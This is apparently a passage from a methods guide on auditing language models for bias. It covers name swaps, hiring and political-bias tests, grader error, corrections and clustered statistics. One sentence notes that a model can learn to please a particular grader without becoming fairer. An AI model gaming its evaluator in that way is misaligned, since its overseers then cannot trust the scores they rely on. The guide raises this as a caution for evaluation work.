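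An explicit label, such as a note that the user is a Black man, removes the ambiguity, but Abeliuk and colleagues note that directly mentioning race can trigger safeguards that mask how the model otherwise behaves. However, *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six kinds of signal and found stronger bias with highly explicit ones than with subtler ones.

Tonneau and colleagues ran the largest comparison of identity signals, with 14.8 million prompts. They signalled the same groups through first names, African American English, an earlier conversation or an explicit label. For each signal, they measured how much the answer to each prompt shifted from the answer without any signal. The correlation between these shifts was about 0.98 when different groups were signalled in the same way, but only about 0.66 when the same group was signalled in different ways. The type of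 signal therefore mattered more than the group. In legal advice, GPT-5.2 appeared to give Black users more favourable answers with some signals and less favourable answers with others.

An audit that uses only names supports conclusions only about names, so an auditor needs several signals to draw broader conclusions about a group. The audit of call-centre grading discussed earlier, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, tried name swaps alone and then combined them with cultural cues, such as a few words of Spanish for a Hispanic worker.

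### Audits of hiring decisions

Gao and colleagues adapted the experiment of Kline, Rose and Walters to 14 models. Each model read 24,024 pairs of candidate profiles, identical except for distinctively Black or white names, and answered yes or no to offering a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine of them favoured Black names, by up to 3 points, although two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men, while the newer models favoured women or showed no gender gap.

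Even GPT-3.5 Turbo made the same decision about both candidates in 94% of pairs. In the remaining 1,396 pairs, it chose the white candidate 953 times and the Black candidate 443 times. McNemar's test, which uses only these split pairs, showed that such an imbalance was very unlikely to arise by chance. The researchers suggest that changes in late-stage training reversed the direction of the bias. This is plausible, but their evidence for the older pattern comes from a single model, and they did not examine how any of the models were trained.

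Audits of this kind keep the prompt simple, but *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that a simple prompt can hide a bias. The researchers gave models real CVs under different names and always instructed them not to discriminate. With little other context, the models selected Black and white candidates for interviews at nearly the same rate, and the gaps for the four open models were below 2 percentage points. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women.

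The racial gap was hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed it, but it returned when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of similar size remained after the researchers deleted every phrase praising diversity from Meta's page, so those phrases alone don't explain the effect.

They also removed the names and signalled race through membership of a college's alumni network, comparing historically Black colleges with mostly white ones nearby. Models favoured the candidates from Black colleges. A college also signals prestige, so, like a name, it does not isolate race. The researchers therefore used separate examples to find the patterns of internal activity that distinguish Black from white people, and neutralised those patterns while the models processed the CVs. The gap shrank considerably, which suggests that the models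 were responding to race and not only to prestige.

Most of these tests had no detailed job description, so they were still not close to real recruitment. But they show that a small gap on a bare prompt is poor evidence that the gap will be small in actual use.

The direction of a gap can also depend on the decision. In the salary experiment by Keita and colleagues, all five models favoured men, whereas most newer models in the phone-interview audit favoured women. The descriptive words explain part of this difference. But when those words were the same for both genders, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter and in one of four acting as a senior expert.

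### Paired political prompts

Developers use a looser form of matching to test for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The tasks include essays, stories, analysis and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades both answers on whether they are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refused. A pair would score badly on even-handedness if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points.

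The table gives the even-handedness scores and shows which models ran with a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts before every conversation.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes |

Anthropic regards the top four models as similar. The models rank differently on the other measures. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%. Anthropic originally published the Sonnet 4.5 figure as 28% and corrected it eleven days later. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%.

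A good case for one policy contains different facts from a good case for its rival, so these pairs are not strictly matched. The grader can compare only general qualities, such as depth and strength of evidence. If the evidence is stronger on one side, two equally strong answers would be misleading.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics. The wording of the five ranges from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5, in its reasoning mode, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for bias along five axes. Four of these are dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, and refusing without good reason. The fifth, asymmetric coverage, applies when an answer emphasises one legitimate view or leaves out others although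 the user didn't ask for one side.

The worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Strongly worded liberal questions shifted the answers more than strongly worded conservative ones. One-sided coverage was among the three most common problems. But the grader scores one answer at a time, so it has to detect a missing viewpoint without comparing the answer with the one given to the opposite question. OpenAI wrote reference answers to help develop and check the scoring, and even these scored above zero.

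OpenAI estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Those responses include recipes and computer code, so the figure is a poor measure of how often political answers are biased.

Both tests are open to the obvious objection that the developers are grading their own models. Each company chose the questions, the standard and the grader, and each uses its standard both to test and to improve its models. A model can learn to score well with a particular grader without becoming fairer in ways the grader doesn't measure. The companies also faced political pressure to publish good results. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) mentions a July 2025 executive order meant to keep "woke" AI out of the US government, and Fortune (2025) connects Anthropic's announcement to the same campaign.

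Anthropic took some steps against this objection. It released its questions and grading instructions, its grader ranked two competitors above Claude, and it repeated part of the grading with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of the even-handedness judgements. But two graders can share a bias, and according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, these two disagreed most about a competitor's model, Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. The comparison is also uneven because Claude ran with a system prompt that asks for political balance, while GPT-5 ran with none. Anthropic acknowledges that such prompts can noticeably change the results.

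Outsiders can avoid self-grading by asking users to judge the answers. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. This method measures answers against users' expectations, which may also be slanted, so it doesn't replace comparing the answers' content.

### Do artificial tests predict realistic behaviour?

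Many standard bias tests use short, contrived questions because they are easy to score. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) checked whether the models that appear least biased on such tests are also the least biased in realistic use. They studied links between gender and occupation in seven models from the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM families.

One short test used sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients" and asked the model who the pronoun referred to. The researchers compared the model's accuracy on pronouns that fitted the stereotype with its accuracy on those that did not. Two other short tests measured whether a male or female word was more likely to follow a phrase such as "accountant is". For the realistic tasks, models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, profiles of imaginary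 product users, and reading exercises for people learning English. The researchers generated 30 or 64 texts for each task and occupation, counted the pronouns and calculated the same three measures of bias.

Choosing a model by the short tests worked no better than choosing at random. Among the three Llama models, the middle-sized one was the least biased on all three short tests, but it was the least biased in only two of the nine realistic comparisons. A random choice would be right in three on average. Results were also inconsistent across the realistic tasks, so a model that did well on bedtime stories did not necessarily do well on user profiles.

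The study tested a small sample of seven models from two families, and only one kind of bias. Its results show that we shouldn't assume a short test predicts realistic behaviour, though some short tests may.

Later work has produced similar findings, though the studies cited here do not repeat the original comparison. In their hiring experiments, Karvonen and Marks found large gaps in models that had looked fair on simpler prompts. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Sorokovikova and colleagues, in which bias was negligible in answers to benchmark questions and most pronounced in advice on salary negotiation. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) argues that exam-style scores depend on arbitrary choices, such as which of ten interchangeable formats to use for the answer options. Using three existing sets of fairness questions, however,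 it obtained stable results for eight models by measuring how firmly a model held its position and how readily it accepted another's. Standard test questions may therefore still be useful if they are scored differently.

### Logs of real conversations

Logs contain questions written by real people rather than artificial tests, but people ask different things about different groups. Suppose a model mentions volunteering in 70% of answers to questions about community life and 20% of answers to questions about crime, regardless of group. If 80% of the questions about group A are about community life and the rest are about crime, the overall mention rate for A is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%. If only half of the questions about group B are about community life, the rate for B is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45%. The log shows a 15-point gap, although the model treats both groups identically on each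 topic.

This is confounding, because the topic affects the answer and also differs between the groups. Comparing answers within each topic would remove the gap here. In a real log, questions on the same topic may still differ in wording, detail or tone, and the auditor can adjust only for recorded differences.

When the groups consist of users, the auditor often doesn't know which group each user belongs to. Abeliuk and colleagues point out that large public collections of conversations lack demographic information, and that gathering it raises consent and privacy problems. Inferring it from the text is unreliable. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked the large model Kimi K2.6 to infer seven characteristics of users from single conversations. The model did better than always guessing the most common group for only two of them, gender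 and English proficiency.

Their main experiment used real conversations from two collections in which participants had described themselves. They added the same questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the end of each conversation and compared three models' answers. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the gap between the highest and lowest groups averaged about $360. Recommendations after different individual conversations could differ by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answers better than the user's characteristics did.

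Auditors try to remove the effect of topic, but that effect can be part of the bias that users experience. If models give worse advice after the kinds of conversation that one group has more often, members of that group receive worse advice, and a name swap will not reveal it. Matched prompts show whether a signal of identity changes the answer, while logs show what people ask and receive. Eloundou and colleagues combined some of the advantages of both by taking their prompts from real conversations and assigning the names at random. This kept a realistic mix of requests and made the names independent of the requests, but it could not detect bias that depends on how different groups write.

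## Turning answers into data

Before an auditor can compare 300 answers about group A with 300 about group B, somebody has to decide which answers mention volunteering. Social scientists call this step coding, and it starts with written rules. "Many residents volunteer" clearly counts as a mention, but "neighbours look after one another" might not.

To check that the rules are clear, two people independently label the same sample of answers. The share of labels they agree on can be misleading. If 95% of answers omit a fact, two people who assigned labels at random in that proportion would still agree about 90% of the time. Many researchers therefore use Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) follows the convention that a value above 0.8 is satisfactory and one below 0.67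 is poor. Researchers then test faster methods against the human labels.

### Word lists and sentiment scores

The simplest method is to search for words such as "volunteer" and "charity". A word list is transparent and applies the same rule to every answer. But it misses "they spend their weekends running the food bank" and wrongly counts "few residents volunteer". To measure both errors, people have to label a random sample that includes answers in which the search found nothing. They have to do this for each group, because if the model paraphrases more when writing about group B, the list will understate that group's mention rate.

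A theme list groups related words. For the audit of care records, Rickman had two language models pull phrases about physical health, mental health, appearance and subjective judgements from the original records, removed the irrelevant ones by hand, and counted the rest in the summaries. Broad themes can hide differences in individual words. BART, an older model, used similar numbers of mental-health words for men and women, but it used "emotional" and "unwise" more for women and "anxious" and "agitated" more for men.

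Sentiment tools score how positive or negative a text is. *AccessEval* (2025), an audit of disability bias, used two common ones, VADER and Regard. VADER relies on a dictionary of positive and negative words, while Regard classifies how favourably a text presents people. Such tools are useful for finding answers that are colder towards one group, and auditors can check the scores against human ratings of tone.

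Dictionary-based sentiment scores are a poor measure of omission, because specific facts often involve unpleasant words. Suppose one answer says that group B is "a wonderful, welcoming community", and another says that group A's volunteers "rebuilt the town after the disaster". A dictionary-based tool will probably give the answer about B a higher score, although only the answer about A contains a specific favourable fact.

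Similarly, in the care records, one of Gemma's summaries of a man listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the matching summary of a woman mentioned only "subsequent health complications". Gemma used fewer health terms for women overall, yet both sentiment tools in Rickman's main analysis rated its summaries of women as more positive. An auditor who looked only at sentiment might have concluded that the model favoured women. The two tools' scores also barely correlated (0.09), and as summaries got longer, one tool rated them more positive and the other more negative.

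### Checklists and graders

A checklist of expected facts, like the one used for clinical notes, measures omission more directly because it records whether each fact is present, absent or wrong, regardless of tone. But it gives a fact in the last line the same weight as one in the first, and human reviewers have to check both the list and a sample of the labels.

In large audits, a grader usually applies the checklist, ideally checking one fact at a time, because judges overlook omissions when they give a single overall verdict. A language model can recognise paraphrases and negations that a word list would misclassify.

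Graders are less reliable on vague qualities. Eloundou and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of two corrections of a user's grammar used simpler language. It chose one with a probability of 100%, while human raters leaned slightly towards the other. Across their sample, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with human ratings at only 0.48 for simple language and 0.67 for technical terminology. Whether an answer mentions volunteering is a more concrete question, but a grader will still get some answers wrong.

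### How errors change the gap

A grader can miss a fact that is present, which lowers its sensitivity, or report one that is absent, which lowers its specificity (1 minus the false positive rate). The mention rate that the auditor observes is

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, and the true rates are 60% for group A and 45% for group B. The observed rate is 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 50% for group A and 0.80 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.55 = 38.75% for group B, so the grader's errors shrink the gap from 15 points to 11.25.

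The gap shrinks because the grader's errors multiply it by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J. Here J is 0.75. A grader that makes the same errors for both groups can't create a gap, and it can't reverse one as long as J is positive. But it makes a real gap harder to detect. With 300 answers about each group, the p-value rises from about 0.0003 to about 0.006.

Errors that depend on the group are much more dangerous. Suppose the model mentions the fact in 60% of answers about both groups, and the grader has a specificity of 95% for both but a sensitivity of 90% for A and 80% for B. The observed rates are

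A: 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 56%

B: 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 50%.

Grading error alone produced this 6-point gap. Collecting more answers makes the problem worse, because the false gap stays the same size while the p-value falls. With 3,000 answers about each group, the p-value would be about three in a million. The same kind of error can also hide a real bias. If the true rates are 60% for A and 45% for B, a grader with a sensitivity of 72.5% for A and 95% for B will report 45.5% for both.

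*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the general rule that, for a numerical outcome, the estimated gap between two groups is wrong by exactly the difference between their average errors, even if the errors cancel out over the whole dataset.

A grader with high overall accuracy can still produce a badly biased estimate. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated 10,000 patient records in which a drug increased the odds of a side effect, with a true regression coefficient of 1.0. A grader that mislabeled a random 15% of the records produced an estimate of 0.62. A second grader was right about 94% of the time, but it missed 25% of the side effects in treated patients and only 1% in untreated patients. Its estimate was 0.37. A third, equally accurate, missed side effects mainly in untreated patients and produced an estimate of 1.43.

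Real graders respond to the group named in a text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and asked four models whether each was positive, neutral or negative. They gave the models each statement without a party name and with each of four parties' names. Adding the name of the far-right Freedom Party made a "negative" label 17.2 percentage points more likely, and adding the Greens' name made a "positive" label 13.9 points more likely. This effect would distort any comparison of how parties write, although a party's name can be useful context for an ambiguous sentence. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

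When language models label data, the direction of their errors is hard to guess. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three models as annotators on six tasks and found that some avoided harmful labels while others used them too often.

### Testing the grader

An auditor can test for this problem by giving the grader texts that differ only in the group named. In the running example, the auditor takes answers with and without the fact, swaps "group A" and "group B", and grades both versions. The labels should stay the same apart from the grader's random variation. Rickman tested sentiment tools this way and dropped one that failed.

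In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for persuasive messages to men and women, then had GPT-4o compare the messages on 19 qualities, such as warmth and directness. To check whether GPT-4o was reacting to gendered words, they replaced words such as "man" and "woman" in one model's messages with neutral ones and had GPT-4o compare the messages again. The average differences on the 19 qualities hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two sets of results. This rules out a strong effect of the explicit words, but GPT-4o may still have inferred the recipient's gender from the rest of the message.

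The next step is to hide the group from the grader during the audit itself, for instance by replacing both names with "the group". When Eloundou and colleagues told GPT-4o which answer went to which group, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often still did after they switched the groups. They reduced the problem by hiding the groups and asking GPT-4o to work out which answer would stereotypically go to which group.

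A text may reveal its writer's group even when the name is hidden. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) had GPT-4o score student essays and, separately, guess the writers' first-language background. For some sets of essays, GPT-4o's scoring errors for non-native speakers were larger when it correctly recognised them as non-native.

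A second grader, preferably from another developer, shows whether the result depends on the choice of grader. When Pauli and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a Qwen model, the two graders' results correlated at 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for political arguments. Two graders can agree on the direction of a gap but differ on its size. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used two graders in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*. Both found bias in the same direction, but its estimated size was 1.6 times with one grader and 3.2 times with the other.

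Two graders can also be wrong in the same way. Yang and Wang reanalysed a trial of a reading programme in which human graders' essay scores had given an effect of 0.44. They had eight models score the same essays, and the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. All eight sets of model scores indicated that the programme worked, but with a smaller effect than the human scores had given. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the closest estimate.

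An auditor who tries several graders can also pick the most convenient result. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 published labelling tasks with 18 models and several wordings of each prompt. In 94% of the cases where the human labels showed no significant effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. An auditor should therefore choose the grader and its instructions before looking at the gap, and report every combination tried.

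### Correcting the estimates with human labels

If people label a random sample of the answers, the auditor can estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity and reverse their effect. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

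With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, the observed 50% for group A becomes (0.50 − 0.05)/0.75 = 60%, and the observed 38.75% for group B becomes 45%. The people who label the sample shouldn't see the group's name either. In the original Austrian experiment, human coders also judged statements differently when the researchers attributed them to the Greens or the Freedom Party.

The auditor needs a separate labelled sample for each group. For example, suppose both true rates are 60% and the grader's specificity is 95% for both groups, but its sensitivity is 90% for A and 80% for B. If the auditor pools the samples and uses the average sensitivity of 85%, the "corrected" rates are 63.75% and 56.25%, which widens the false gap from 6 points to 7.5. With separate estimates, both corrected rates are 60%.

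Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real example of this when comparing two models. The mathematics is the same as for comparing two groups. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on a set of biology questions. The grader, Mistral Large, was poor at judging Qwen's answers (J = 0.38) and close to useless on Gemma's (J = 0.09). The table shows the estimates of Gemma's lead.

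| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader labels | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one shared sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate samples | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong answer much worse, and the result still looked statistically convincing. Using separate samples removed the false certainty, but dividing by such a small J left an interval too wide to use. Only PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval missed the true value.

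PPI++ is a form of prediction-powered inference, a method that starts from the human labels and uses the grader to refine them:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate in all answers − grader's rate in the sample).

The method sets the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the grader is poor, λ approaches zero and the result depends almost entirely on the human labels. Lee and colleagues point out that the estimate can be biased if the fact is more or less common in the labelled sample than in the full collection. Drawing the sample at random from each group's answers avoids this.

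Fiedler recommends reporting J for each side of a comparison, and the difference between the two values, before trusting any correction. A small difference is reassuring but doesn't guarantee that a shared correction will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the difference in J was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction turned a true lead of 0.3 points into an apparent deficit of 8.9.

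The number of human labels also limits how much a grader can help. Suppose people label 200 answers about each group and find a 15-point gap. Their labels alone give a confidence interval from about 5 to 25 points. If a grader with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity labels another 10,000 answers about each group, the interval narrows only to about 6 to 24 points with the Rogan–Gladen formula, and to about 8.5 to 21.5 with PPI++. For a collection of 600 answers, having people label them all would be simpler.

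Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the Rogan–Gladen formula on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of model answers. None of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough for the formula to beat an estimate made directly from the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

Corrections also make real differences easier to miss. Baumann and colleagues tested 2,361 hypotheses with model labels. Even with the best models, they reached the wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, more often by missing a real effect than by reporting a false one. Using just 100 human labels and no model labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without correction. Statistical corrections reduced false positives to the intended level but raised the share of real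 effects missed by up to 60 percentage points.

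## Testing whether groups are treated differently

Suppose an auditor collects and labels 400 answers about each group, each to a different prompt. The favourable fact appears in 240 of the answers about group A (60%) and 180 of those about group B (45%). Suppose also that the labels are correct, since a grader's errors can shrink, hide or create a gap.

### The two-proportion test

Shuffling the labels, as described earlier, gives a p-value for any two groups of answers. The two-proportion test gives nearly the same result with a formula. It divides the gap by its standard error, which is the typical size of the gaps that chance alone would produce. If the model treated both groups alike, the best estimate of the shared mention rate would be 420/800 = 52.5%, so

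z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √(0.525 × 0.475 × (1/400 + 1/400)) = 0.15 / 0.0353 ≈ 4.25.

Chance alone produces a z beyond 1.96 in either direction about 5% of the time, and beyond 4.25 about twice in a hundred thousand. For the confidence interval, the auditor uses each group's own rate instead of the shared one. This gives a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% interval from about 8 to 22 points.

### How many answers an audit needs

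Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a given size if it exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. The number of answers needed per group is then

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. To detect 60% against 45%, the auditor needs about 173 answers per group. To detect 60% against 57%, the auditor needs about 4,230, because a gap one fifth the size takes roughly 25 times as many answers.

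With 400 answers per group, the test would detect the 15-point gap 99% of the time but the 3-point gap only about 14% of the time. An underpowered test also exaggerates the gaps it detects. At this sample size, only an observed gap of about 7 points or more is significant, so a true 3-point gap that passes the test will look more than twice its real size. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this kind of power calculation. Its documentation cites a 2020 finding by Card and colleagues that standard test sets in language research are too small to reliably detect many of the effects that papers report.

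### McNemar's test for matched pairs

The two-proportion test treats the answers about A and the answers about B as unrelated. If the auditor used 400 matched pairs of prompts, each answer about A has a partner about B, and the results might look like this:

| | Answer about B mentions the fact | Answer about B omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer about A mentions the fact | 150 | 90 | 240 |
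| Answer about A omits it | 30 | 130 | 160 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 400 |

In 280 pairs the two answers agree, so those pairs favour neither group. The whole gap comes from the other 120: (90 − 30)/400 = 15 points. If the model treated the groups alike, each of these split pairs would be equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin toss. McNemar's test asks how surprising 90 heads and 30 tails would be:

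z = (90 − 30) / √(90 + 30) ≈ 5.5.

This is stronger evidence than the z of 4.25 from the same totals, because matching removes the variation between prompts that lead the model to mention volunteering whichever group they name and prompts that never do. If the two answers in a pair were no more alike than answers to unrelated prompts, about 132 pairs would favour A and 72 would favour B, giving a z of 4.2, so matching would not have helped. Matching also helps with numerical scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows that analysing the differences between two models' scores question by question reduces noise whenever the models tend to do badly on the same questions.

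The size of the gap also depends on how many pairs agree. If the 90 and 30 split pairs came from 4,000 pairs instead of 400, z would be the same, but the gap would be 1.5 percentage points instead of 15. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) lists McNemar's test as a suitable choice for yes-or-no outcomes and recommends that researchers report effect sizes alongside their tests.

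### Asking the same prompt repeatedly

Models sample their answers, so auditors often ask each prompt several times and average the results. Miller's analysis shows how far this helps. If an auditor asks n prompts K times each, the variance (the squared standard error) of the average is

(variance between prompts + variance within a prompt / K) / n.

Repetition reduces only the second term. In Miller's example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest difference that a comparison can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5, and unlimited repetition would lower it only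 to about 6.6.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to remove the noise with less computation, unless the auditor wants to study the model at that temperature. Suppose whether the model mentions a fact depends on a single token, which it chooses with probability 60% for group A and 45% for group B. At temperature zero, the model would always mention the fact for A and never for B. If the probabilities were 60% and 55%, it would always mention the fact for both groups, and the auditor would miss the bias.

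### When 400 answers are worth 60

Suppose that the 400 answers about each group came from only 20 prompts, with 20 answers to each, and that the auditor used different prompts for the two groups. Answers to the same prompt resemble each other. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how much: it is 0 if answers to one prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if they are all the same. With m answers per prompt, the variance is larger than for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

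design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, and the 400 answers are worth about 400/6.7 ≈ 60 independent ones. The z of 4.25 falls to 4.25/√6.7 ≈ 1.6, which is no longer significant, and the 95% interval runs from about 3 points in B's favour to 33 in A's. More answers to the same prompts would hardly help, because twenty prompts with this correlation can never be worth more than 20/0.3 ≈ 67 independent answers.

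A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage, on behalf of users from ten countries, and compared how individualist the advice was with survey data from each country. Answers to the same dilemma had a correlation of 0.27. Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice was 0.89 points more individualist than the survey data on a five-point scale. A test that treated every answer as independent gave a t-statistic (which reads like z here) of 10.8. Statistical models that allowed for clustering gave a z between 3.9 and 6.8, which is much weaker evidence but still supports the conclusion.

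Even a small correlation within clusters matters when the clusters are large. In *AMEL* (2026), Temkit studied whether a model that has just given a run of "no" verdicts becomes more likely to say "no" again. The study used 63 test items and collected about 133 scores per item. Scores for the same item had a correlation of just 0.066, yet Temkit estimates that all 8,387 scores carried only as much information as about 870 independent ones. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of code editing that ran each task 13 times, found design effects of up to 12.4. In the worst case, the repeated runs were so nearly identical that 13 gave little more information than one.

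Large totals can therefore be misleading. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 19,800 classifications of emergency calls by 11 models. It found the largest effects for signs of Muslim identity, mainly in calls whose urgency was ambiguous. But the calls came from only 15 pairs of scenarios, five for each kind of identity. For each model, scenario and language, the researchers compared 30 runs of each version as if the runs were independent. These runs used ten opening and closing phrases, three times each, at temperature zero. If the three repeats were identical, there were only ten distinct observations, and the t-statistic was too large by a factor of about 1.7. Both versions used the same phrases, and ignoring this could have made the t-statistic too small. A more serious problem is that five scenarios are few for a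 general conclusion about religion or race.

Whether clustering is a problem depends on what the auditor wants to know. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to using language models in psychology, notes that repeated answers in fresh conversations may be independent draws from the model's distribution for that prompt. If the auditor cares only about these 20 prompts, perhaps because a company's product uses no others, the simple test is acceptable. But an auditor usually wants to know how the model writes about groups A and B in general, in which case the prompts are a sample of 20.

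The best remedy is to use more prompts. To detect the 15-point gap with 80% power at a correlation of 0.3, an auditor needs 173 prompts per group with one answer each, or about 58 prompts with 20 answers each (nearly 1,160 answers). In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) tested the effect of varying prompts, using 401 templates about stereotypes. With the same number of answers, a bias score from a single template missed the reference value by 10.6 points on average, compared with 1.9 for a score from a random mix of templates.

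### Pairing, mixed models and resampling by prompt

The auditor can still analyse existing prompts correctly. Suppose both groups had the same 20 prompts, and the model answered each prompt 20 times per group. The simplest method is to calculate the gap between the groups on each prompt and run a paired t-test, which divides the average gap by its standard error. The sample size is now 20, the number of gaps. Prompts that elicit the fact often for both groups no longer add noise. If the two groups' true rates have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the test statistic rises from about 1.6 to about 3.1.

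A mixed model makes the same comparison by regression and copes better with missing answers, unequal numbers of answers and several layers of clustering. In outline,

outcome = average + group difference + prompt effect + prompt-by-group effect + remaining noise.

The group difference is the number the auditor wants. The model treats the prompt effects as random draws from a wider population of prompts and estimates how much they vary. For a yes-or-no outcome, the left side is usually the log-odds of a mention. The prompt-by-group effect allows the gap to vary between prompts. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the gap is the same on every prompt, and in this example would raise z to about 4.9 without any new evidence.

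*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a badly specified statistical model can also make comparisons less precise. The study compared six language models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects. Its first mixed model included an effect for each subject but not for each question, so it lost the benefit of pairing the language models' answers by question. Adding the question effect reduced the standard error of a comparison from 1.57 to 1.30 points, close to the 1.28 points from a paired test.

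A third method, the cluster bootstrap, needs fewer assumptions. The auditor draws 20 prompts at random from the original 20 with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps every answer to each prompt drawn. The auditor then calculates the gap, repeats the procedure a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. Resampling individual answers would repeat the mistake of treating answers to the same prompt as independent. With only 20 prompts, the interval tends to be slightly too narrow.

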